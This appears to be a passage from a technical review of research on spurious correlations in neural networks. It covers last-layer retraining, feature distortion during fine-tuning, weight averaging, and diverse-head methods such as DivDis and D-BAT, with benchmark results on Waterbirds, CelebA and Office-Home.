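Le, Schlötterer and Seifert asked whether retraining the last layer removes the shortcut or only reduces its influence. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), they used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases do. They pasted patches onto some malignant images for testing.

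| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |

The refitted head caught far more cancers but raised false alarms on 22% of the benign lesions without a patch, up from 6%. Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image activated each feature. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear head can raise or lower the weight of such a feature but cannot separate its two uses. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

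Chew and Wang trace much of this mixing in convolutional networks to the pooling step. Suppose a channel outputs 4 where the vehicle is and 2 where the digit is. After averaging, the head receives 3, and no weight on that number can recover the 4. To measure the mixing, they swapped the vehicle for one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same for the digit. The vehicle's share of the total change was 69.9% for an ordinary network, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut.

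They replaced the averaging with a small attention module that computes a weight for each position from the image itself, then trained the module and the head on balanced images while keeping the backbone frozen. The vehicle's share rose to 95.2%, so the feature maps already contained the information. Retraining the last convolutional layer, which has more weights than the attention module, gave only 85.7%.

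The gains in accuracy were smaller. The attention module's minority-group accuracy was 79.0% on the digit-and-vehicle images and 74.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 75.6% and 73.3% for last-layer retraining. The network now relied on the vehicle almost as much as one trained without the shortcut, so its remaining errors probably come from weak vehicle features. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the module did no better than an ordinary refit.

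For diverse heads, this is a reason to attach them before the pooling step, where the core feature may still be within reach.

### Current vision and vision-language models

Newer backbones are more likely to contain the features a task needs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision transformer pretrained without labels. With the transformer frozen and one linear head trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was more accurate than its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, by 6 on sketches, and by 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. The head saw no such images in training, so the gain comes from the features. However, these test sets do not isolate a single shortcut, and an ordinary head can still rely on one even when the features are strong, as the Waterbirds results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 showed.

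In a vision-language model, the language model takes the place of the head, using the output of an image encoder to answer questions about the picture. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three such models built on CLIP by switching off parts of their attention. They found that CLIP's features already contained the information about the image's content in a form the language model could use directly. When they weakened those features, the language model made up for most of the loss.

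But the language model does not use everything it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared models' answers with what could be read directly from their internal image representations, on four visual tasks that included judging art style and visual similarity. On all four, the models used less than their representations held. There were few cases where the representation was wrong but the answer was right.

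Shortcuts affect these models too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 questions about images in which a misleading association points to the wrong answer, and generated ten new images for each. Vision-language models scored 31 to 50 points lower on the generated images than on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 51.5%. Changing the prompt did not help. Fine-tuning on a varied set of such cases raised accuracy, even on shortcuts not in the fine-tuning set, but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

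That improvement on unseen shortcuts more likely came from the models reweighting features they already had than from learning new ones, since the fine-tuning images did not show those shortcuts. Probing the image features before and after fine-tuning would test this. As in last-layer retraining, the models learned from labelled counterexamples which features to rely on, but here examples of some shortcuts also helped with others.

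## When does a pretrained network lack a needed feature, or lose it in fine-tuning?

A network can lack a feature because its training never required it to separate that feature from its surroundings, or it can lose the feature when fine-tuning on narrow or noisy data overwrites it. A new head cannot repair either failure, because it can use only what the backbone outputs. Last-layer retraining worked on Waterbirds because the backbone had learned the needed feature and fine-tuning had not overwritten it.

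### A language model that never learned the feature

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built a small artificial language in which they could control how varied the training text was. It has 100 facts and 10 templates. A fact is a pair of tokens that belong together, like a country and its capital. A template is a rule for generating background tokens, plus two positions for the fact's tokens. The network reads the first half of a sequence, which contains a fact's first token, and has to continue it with the second token in the right place. The test combines facts with templates they never appeared in during training, so the network needs to recognise a fact whatever template surrounds it.

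Diversity here is the share of templates in which each fact appears, a property of the data rather than a penalty. At 0.1 every fact appears in one of the ten templates, and at 0.9 in nine. Each fact and each template appears about as often at 0.1 as at 0.9, and only the combinations change. At every setting, a four-layer transformer eventually reached perfect accuracy on the combinations it had seen, but its accuracy on unseen combinations depended on diversity. Behnia and colleagues then applied last-layer retraining to the output layer, which turns the last features into token scores.

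| Features from a model trained at | Output layer retrained at | Rest of the network | Result on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | frozen | little better than before |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | frozen | perfect |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | trained further | falls from perfect |

The first row shows a failure that last-layer retraining cannot fix, because the features did not support the task even when the output layer was refit on varied data. In the second row, the features were good enough that narrow data sufficed to fit an output layer. In the third row, later training did damage. The same narrow data produced a good output layer in the second row, so the harm must come from changes in the rest of the network. Refitting the output layer on varied data after that damage would show whether the feature was gone or only harder to use, but Behnia and colleagues do not report that test.

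They plot those three results as curves, but they give numbers for a related experiment. They trained new networks at diversity 0.1 with some parts copied from the 0.9 model and held fixed. After 10,000 training steps, a network with no copied parts recalled 47.6% of facts in unseen combinations. Copying the output layer raised recall to 60.0%, but this advantage had still not led to successful recall by 30,000 steps. Copying the embeddings, the table that turns each input token into a vector, lowered recall to 5.4%, although the network then put facts in the right position 99.4% of the time. Copying both raised recall to 88.8%, and also copying the attention patterns raised it to 96.3%.

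Networks with one, four and ten layers all failed to recall facts at the lowest diversity, although the deeper ones learned faster. The weights that work on every combination also minimise the training loss at a diversity of 0.1, but training found other weights that fit the seen combinations equally well. The networks are tiny, with feature vectors of 32 numbers, and web text usually repeats a fact in many wordings, so in a large language model this failure is most likely for facts that occur in only one kind of context.

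### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Large vision backbones have seen far more varied data than that. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested how much this protects them after fine-tuning. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. The study measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that prediction.

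The prediction came from 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. The comparison covered 55 models that other researchers had pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings, some pretrained models beat the prediction by a wide margin. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected the same way as the originals, no pretrained model beat it by more than 1.80 points. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs.

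Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that whether pretraining helps under a distribution shift depends on whether the new data contain inputs unlike any in the training set. A shift from day to night does, and pretraining can supply features that work on the night images. If the shift only changes how often familiar combinations occur, such as cats appearing outdoors more often, the training data have already determined how the model behaves on them.

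In the toy bird model, a linear head with weights w_s on shape and w_b on background gives a waterbird on land the score w_s − w_b. If shape and background agree in every training image, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed and the starting weights decide how the model classifies the bird. If they disagree in some training images, the data determine both weights and the starting point no longer matters. More generally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, gradient descent leaves the starting weights unchanged in exactly the directions along which the training inputs do not vary.

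By this reasoning, pretraining can't help a model fine-tuned on Waterbirds, where bird and background don't match in 5% of the images, but it could matter if the correlation were complete. This conclusion holds only as far as the linear model does. In practice, a new head usually starts from random weights, which don't favor shape.

Their experiments agree with the rule. They altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers on each version. Two of the alterations, a colour tint that matched the label only in training and a change in class frequencies, added nothing new at test time, and effective robustness on both was close to zero. The other two, a tint never seen in training and upside-down images, were new at test time, and the pretrained models were clearly more robust on them.

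This does not contradict the last-layer retraining results, in which pretrained features proved very useful on Waterbirds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, including the head, on the biased data, so the model could have a good feature and still not use it. They also combined CLIP pretraining with last-layer retraining on satellite photographs, where the test images came from later years than the training images and models did worse on some regions than others. The two methods fixed largely different mistakes, and using both fixed most of the mistakes that either one fixed alone.

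They also show that a pretrained model may need very little unbiased data. For the blond-hair task in CelebA, they took photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair to the other class. Fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on only 64 of these images, counting both originals and copies, gave better worst-group accuracy than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, even though the 64 included no men.

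### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

Noisy labels can make a network lose a feature during fine-tuning. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) found that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature disagrees with the training labels much less than the shortcut does. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images and the bird in none. In many real datasets, experts mislabel difficult images, so the core feature disagrees with some labels too.

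Ye and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network in which both features predict the label with some error. Let η_core and η_spu be the standard deviations of the noise in the core feature and the shortcut. The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

If the core feature is half as noisy as the shortcut, α is 0.8. If it is twice as noisy, α is 0.2. Retraining the last layer on data where the shortcut is useless then has to scale up a weak core signal, which also scales up the shortcut signal mixed into the features, and that signal is now pure noise. When the core noise η_core is below the shortcut noise η_spu, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. This factor is 1.25 when the core feature is half as noisy as the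 shortcut and 1.01 when it is a tenth as noisy. When η_core is above η_spu, the error can be several times the best possible.

An experiment on Waterbirds flipped labels so that up to 10% disagreed with the bird, while the background's error rate stayed at 5%. With clean labels, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 before refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over refitting on the untouched pretrained network. With 10% of labels wrong, fine-tuning lowered it by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy when 6% of labels were wrong, just above the background's 5%, as the theory predicts.

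Their remedy protects part of the pretrained representation from the labels:

1. Run the pretrained network on the training images and find the principal components of its features, which do not depend on the labels.
2. Freeze that copy of the network and keep those directions as a fixed share of the final features.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the network on the labels to produce the remaining features, together with a head that reads both parts.
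4. Refit the head on data where the shortcut fails.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds after refitting the head | Clean labels | 6% wrong | 10% wrong | Average over six noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features fine-tuned | 95.0 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| A quarter frozen | 94.5 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half frozen | 94.8 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| All frozen | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

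These figures are higher than the earlier Waterbirds results partly because Ye and colleagues count only two groups, one for each background. The last row barely changes with the noise because those features were never trained on the labels. Most of the protection on Waterbirds therefore comes from keeping good ImageNet features, and fine-tuning adds one or two points when the labels are clean. On CelebA the method gained only 0.3 points on average. The method doubles the size of the final network, and it can preserve a feature only if pretraining made it prominent enough to appear in the principal components.

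### Why full fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can damage good features even when the labels are correct and there is no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces the damage to the head, which usually starts from random or zero weights. While the head is still inaccurate, its errors cause large updates to the backbone.

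Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained backbone computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct output is 2h. The head multiplies h by v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always 0, but after the distribution shift it isn't.

Linear probing, which trains only the head, learns v = 2 and is right on every input. Fine-tuning also adjusts b₁ and stops when v × b₁ = 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6. But b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is zero in every training example. The fine-tuned model therefore has zero training error but multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2, an error of more than a third.

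If the head starts at v = 2, the error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. The proposed remedy therefore trains a linear head on frozen features first, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. The experiments compared the three methods using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 backbones on six training sets and ten shifted test sets.

| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
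|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Stopping fine-tuning when accuracy on the shifted data peaked raised that accuracy only to 61.3%, so training too long is not the main cause of the low accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on Living17, the animal dataset. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on ordinary images and 0.0167 on shifted ones. The theory predicts more movement on ordinary images, though the difference here is small. Probing before fine-tuning cut the movement to 0.0011 on ordinary images and 0.0009 on shifted ones.

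Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two test sets that most resembled their training data, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. The theory assumes good features and test inputs that vary in ways the training data did not. The theory is less useful when the problem is a shortcut. A linear head trained on Waterbirds relies on the background, as the CLIP results showed, so fine-tuning from that head starts with the same reliance even if it leaves the shape features intact.

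### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another way to limit the damage is to fine-tune and then go halfway back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, named this WiSE-FT. It starts from a model such as CLIP, which can classify images without any training on the task by comparing them with captions that contain the class names. If θ₀ holds those weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, the final model uses

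(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than either original. Accuracy stays high all along the line between the two networks' weights because the second was fine-tuned from the first, whereas averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. On six further shifts, including satellite images and video frames, the averaged network beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it lost at most 0.3 points on ordinary data.

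The average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models does better than you would expect from a compromise between them. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that it correctly classifies many images that both models get wrong. They attribute this to the two models relying on different shortcuts.

In one example, the dogs in the training data are black and stand on floors, the cows are dotted and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses animal shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and chooses cow. The second scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and chooses camel. Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly favors dog, because both models got some evidence for dog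 from its shape while their mistakes favored different animals.

Lin and colleagues analyzed a larger case in which two models each use two core features and three shortcuts, and have no features in common. After the shift, each shortcut takes a random value with probability p. If we ignore small noise terms, one model's accuracy is 1 − p³/9, and averaging the two models' scores gives an accuracy of 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, these are 91.9% and 97.3%. Averaging weights instead of scores gives extra influence to features that both models use, which helps if those are mostly core features.

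They then trained two networks on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each a separate shortcut. At the mildest shift, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. At the strongest shift, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging gave 29.3%. With only one coloured patch, averaging hardly helped, because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

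Lin and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model is overconfident, so it dominates when averaged with the original model. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, its average confidence was above 70% while its accuracy was 37%. They fine-tuned CLIP with two standard techniques that reduce overconfidence and averaged the resulting weights with the original ones.

| CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
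|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| WiSE-FT with less confident fine-tuning | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Averaging diverse predictors avoids having to choose among them. It helps when there are many shortcuts and they fail independently. Waterbirds, however, has one main shortcut, the background. For a waterbird on land, the predictions of a head that uses only shape and an equally confident head that uses only background cancel out, so someone still has to choose between the heads.

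### Building diversity into the backbone

If two images produce the same feature vector, each head gives both the same score, regardless of the number of heads or the strength of the penalty between them. If the backbone lacks the core feature, a diversity penalty would therefore have to act on the representation. Training a shared backbone with a penalty between heads can't supply the missing feature, because the backbone can satisfy the penalty by duplicating channels.

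Rich feature learning methods try to make the backbone learn every useful feature in the training data before a later stage determines which ones the model relies on. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), this order matters because later robust training is unlikely to strengthen a feature that the first stage learned poorly. Earlier methods got variety by training whole networks several times from different starting points, and the paper criticises this approach as unstable and compute-intensive. Its method, FeAT, trains in rounds and focuses each new round on examples that the previous one got wrong.

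FeAT is weakest when the shortcut is perfect. If the first round fits every training example, the later rounds have no mistakes to learn from and repeat ordinary training. Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* and propose DOREEN, a method that does not depend on mistakes. It trains two feature extractors and joins their outputs. One penalty discourages the second extractor from repeating features of the first, and another, aimed at the duplicated-channel problem, discourages copies within each extractor.

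The argument for the first penalty is a comparison of losses. Suppose the first extractor's features can reach a loss of λ, and a feature counts as informative if it reaches a loss of at most δ by itself. If the second extractor learns a feature the first already has, its loss is at least λ plus the penalty. If it learns a new informative feature, its loss is at most δ. A penalty above δ − λ therefore gives the new feature the lower loss. If background reaches a loss of 0.05 and shape 0.20, the penalty has to exceed 0.15. A gradient penalty puts the same pressure on heads, but this penalty acts on the networks that build the features.

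The penalty compares the values of the last-layer features across a set of training images, so it needs no double backpropagation. Its compute grows with the cube of the number of features. For ResNet-50's 2,048 features, that is about 9 billion operations, roughly two forward passes on one image. Most of the added compute comes from the second extractor, which doubles the size of the network to be trained.

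The supplement to *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* describes controlled tests with four-layer networks on coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut. In one version, colour matches the label in every training image, and Bonsai, an older method, could not run because it found no examples to work with. The second stage uses methods such as V-REx, which penalises a model whose loss differs between training environments. Colour predicts the label perfectly in both environments, so this penalty gives no reason to prefer shape, even if the network has learned both features.

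Leng and colleagues report that DOREEN improves OOD accuracy with several second-stage methods. They ran their experiments on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and the approach has not been tested on backbones as large as current foundation models. *DIVINE*, a 2025 method, has the same aim. It suppresses the dominant features step by step, so that the network has to learn subtler ones.

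## Can diverse heads find the right feature when a shortcut predicts every training label?

Diverse heads can find the right feature if they also train on unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the core feature disagree. On a version of Waterbirds where the background matches the bird in every labelled training image, one of two heads trained to make independent predictions on such unlabelled images reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. Sixteen labelled images were enough to pick the better head. But results depend heavily on the pretrained network and on how often the two features disagree in the unlabelled images, and adding more heads does not make up for a bad choice of network or images.

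### Why the training images cannot settle it

When shape and background are completely correlated, a shape head and a background head do equally well on the training images and on held-out images from the same source, so refitting a head on either set cannot favour one over the other.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) built test cases from three standard datasets by deleting every training example that contradicts the shortcut. This removed 240 photographs from Waterbirds. In their CelebA version, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the shortcut is lipstick. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word. The table compares their method, DivDis, with two methods designed for shortcuts that fail on some training examples: group DRO, and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first network gets wrong.

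| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 71.5 |

The two older methods need at least a few counterexamples to upweight, and here there are none. However, DivDis scored lower than group DRO (67.1% versus 83.7%) on one of three further CelebA versions, where the label is wavy hair and the shortcut is high cheekbones.

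### Two ways to reward disagreement

DivDis and D-BAT, published the same month, both train every head to fit the training labels and add a loss term computed from the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new conditions. With two classes, 0 and 1, pᵢ(a | x) is the probability that head i gives to class a on image x.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Agree to Disagree*, rewards maximal disagreement. Its term is the average over unlabelled images of

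−ln [ p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x) + p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x) ]

The bracket is the chance that the two heads give different answers if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities.

DivDis rewards statistical independence. Its term is the mutual information between the heads' answers,

Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b)) ], summed over all pairs of classes a and b

where p(a, b) is the average of p₁(a | x) p₂(b | x) over the unlabelled images, and p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the heads' average probabilities for each class. The term is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. A second term keeps each head's overall share of each class close to a chosen proportion, usually the one in the training labels, so that a head cannot become independent by giving every image the same answer.

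Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head can always give the opposite answer to its partner while relying on the same feature. To compare the two, suppose the classes are equally common and each head always gives 90% probability to the class it chooses.

| Share of unlabelled images on which the heads agree | D-BAT term | DivDis term |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.71 | 0.22 |
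| Half | 0.96 | 0 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.22 |

If head 1 uses background and half of the unlabelled birds are on the wrong background, a head that uses shape agrees with head 1 on half of the images and has the lowest possible DivDis term. If every unlabelled bird is on the wrong background, the shape head never agrees with head 1 and has the lowest D-BAT term. For this second case, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when the first model relies on only one of two equally predictive binary features, the second model that minimises the D-BAT objective relies only on the other.

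Neither term contains a gradient, so neither needs double backpropagation. A DivDis training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one because the network also processes a batch of unlabelled images. Its heads are single layers on a shared backbone, so extra heads add almost no time. D-BAT trains a separate network for each ensemble member, one after another, starting with one trained in the ordinary way. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training the networks together was unstable and could lose the simplest predictor, which is sometimes the right one.

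### Comparisons with the gradient penalty

A shared backbone can make a gradient penalty ineffective by storing the same feature in several channels. A disagreement term avoids this problem because heads that use copies of one feature make the same predictions, so Lee and colleagues could train the backbone along with the heads. They compared the two approaches on the four-tile collages, giving DivDis unlabelled collages whose tiles disagree.

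| Accuracy (%) of the best head on each tile | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate networks | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 heads on a shared backbone | 99.6 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| DivDis, 2 heads on a shared backbone | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads on a shared backbone | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

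Four DivDis heads did about as well as 16 separate networks, with roughly a fifteenth as many weights. On collages with twice the height and width, 16 networks with the gradient penalty used only the digit, while four DivDis heads still scored 73.0% on SVHN and 69.2% on Fashion-MNIST. The gradient penalty still scored higher on the original collages when Teney and colleagues used 96 networks, and it did so without access to the unlabelled collages, in which the tiles vary separately.

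On the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, two networks trained with the gradient penalty reached 33.4% worst-group accuracy, about the same as two ordinary networks at 34.8%. This is a weak test of the penalty, since Teney and colleagues used 8 to 128 networks. It does show how the penalty performs when a user can train only a couple of predictors and does not use unlabelled images.

### Four labels against 128

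To choose between heads that differ, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how far apart the heads' predictions are and request labels for the top few. For a shape head and a background head, the top images are mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so almost every label is evidence against one of the heads. Labels for randomly chosen images are less useful because the heads agree on many of them.

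They tested this with between 4 and 128 labelled target images, against two methods that train on the labels:

- ordinary training with the labelled minority images added to the training set
- last-layer retraining on a group-balanced set of the same size

DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. It needs so few labels because it uses them only to choose between two already trained heads.

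The comparison is not quite equal, since DivDis also trained on the whole unlabelled validation set, which the other two methods did not use. It does show that unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the right feature predict different classes can replace most of the labels. The training stage matters as well as the choice between heads. When Lee and colleagues used labels to choose between two ordinary networks, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%.

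They also bound the number of randomly chosen labels needed to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 50 points and a 5% chance of a wrong choice, the formula gives 35 labels. Raising the number of heads to 64 gives only 63. Shrinking the gap to 5 points, with two heads, gives about 3,500, but then a wrong choice also does less harm. In practice fewer are enough. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one actively chosen label found the better head, and so did 32 random ones.

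A person can sometimes choose a head without any target labels. For one of the same training images, heat maps of what influenced each head showed one relying on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels referred to vehicles could use these maps to pick the right head.

The gains were smaller on a shortcut that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that treats it, and an ordinary classifier partly learns to detect the drain. DivDis raised the area under the curve from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain, while for patients with one it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. Lee and colleagues also sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a hospital could do only if it already suspected that the drain was a shortcut.

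### The mix of unlabelled images

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They describe the unlabelled data by its spurious ratio, the share of images on which the shortcut still gives the right label. The ratio is 1 if the images look like the training set, 0.5 if shape and background are unrelated, and 0 if every bird is on the wrong background.

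In their simplest case, each input consists of one core number and one shortcut number. The classifiers are linear, and the first model uses only the shortcut. When the ratio is 0, the second D-BAT model uses only the core number, while the second DivDis model weights the two numbers equally. At a ratio of 0.25, the DivDis model gives the core number one and a half times the weight of the shortcut. At 0.5, the DivDis model uses only the core number, and the D-BAT model is the exact reverse of the first model, so it gets the training labels wrong. D-BAT therefore finds the right rule only at 0, and DivDis only at 0.5.

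The same pattern appeared with a small convolutional network on the digit-and-vehicle images. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the ratio differed from the one that suited it, and both methods approached chance as the ratio neared 1. Tuning the strength of the disagreement term or training more heads did not restore the lost accuracy.

The differences were much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the shortcut. The DivDis figures come from a version that trains its heads one after another, to match D-BAT.

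| Average accuracy (%) on CelebA | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, trained sequentially | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its own ratio, but lost only one or two points at the other method's ratio. The large loss came when the unlabelled images looked just like the training set. The 30-point loss is therefore closer to a worst case on artificial images than to a typical loss.

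The Waterbirds validation set that Lee and colleagues used as unlabelled data has half of each kind of bird on each background, the mix that suits DivDis best. Photographs collected without such planning would probably suit it less well, because most waterbirds are near water and the share of birds on their usual background would be nearer 1.

The unlabelled images need not contain the classes that the heads will face later. When Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on digit-and-garment images, using unlabelled images with garments that appeared in neither the training nor the test set lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 89.0%. On digit-and-vehicle images, replacing the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with frogs, cats and other classes lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training.

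A more worrying limit for large models is that a network can satisfy D-BAT without learning a new feature. If the unlabelled images differ from the training images in any way, a flexible network can learn to tell them apart, then agree with the first network on the training images and disagree with it on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues say that larger networks do this more easily. They set the strength of the disagreement term between 1 and 0.000001, and their larger networks needed the weaker settings.

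### Why diversity alone guarantees nothing

Benoit and colleagues prove that a large, very diverse set of heads can be useless. With two classes and N unlabelled images, 2N − 1 heads can all fit the training data even though no two agree on more than half of the unlabelled images and none gets more than half of them right. The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2N binary strings of length N, any two of which differ in at least half of their positions. Each string represents a possible labelling of the images. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change where any two strings differ, so one string can always be made to match the true labelling. The other 2N − 1 strings then each get at least half of the images wrong.

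A set of heads can be diverse by any reasonable standard even if none of them beats chance. Suppose seven heads sort four unlabelled photographs into two classes. Six of them each get a different pair of photographs right, and the seventh gets all four wrong. If two of the six share one correct photograph, as when one is right on the first and second and the other on the first and third, they agree on that photograph and on the one they both get wrong. If they share no correct photograph, they agree on none. The seventh head agrees with each of the others on two. Every pair of heads therefore disagrees on at least two photographs, but the best heads classify only two correctly.

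The construction requires networks that can label the unlabelled images in any way. It shows that bad sets exist but not that training finds them. The reply is that gradient training and pretraining narrow the search to a few sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues tested both parts of this reply.

One test of whether the heads' rules were sensible is how consistently networks learn them. Two networks were trained from different random starts on the same labels, and their agreement was measured on new images. On Waterbirds, they agreed on 84% of images when trained on the true labels and 55% when trained on random labels. Agreement was 89% for the rules that D-BAT found and 91% for those that DivDis found, so the heads had learned real patterns rather than arbitrary ones. But these networks started from random weights, and their worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis.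 Starting from ImageNet weights raised these figures to 59.1% and 81.3%, while agreement stayed high at 86%. Gradient training favours rules that a network can learn easily, but on Waterbirds a rule based on the bird was among them only with pretraining.

### The backbone matters as much as the loss

Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, six of which are in the table. The second dataset, Office-Home, has 65 kinds of household object, with product photos and clip art for training and ordinary photographs for testing. Supervised pretraining used ImageNet's labels, while MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO pretrain without labels.

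| Accuracy (%): ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Waterbirds, complete correlation (worst group) | Office-Home (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 / 36.1 / 49.4 | 25.2 / 27.1 / 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
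| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3 |

Using the second-best backbone instead of the best lost 10 to 21 points, depending on the dataset and method. The supervised ResNet-50 was best on Waterbirds and the supervised ViT-B/16 on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these results. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was best on neither dataset. The DINO transformer came third on ImageNet but failed almost completely with DivDis on both datasets.

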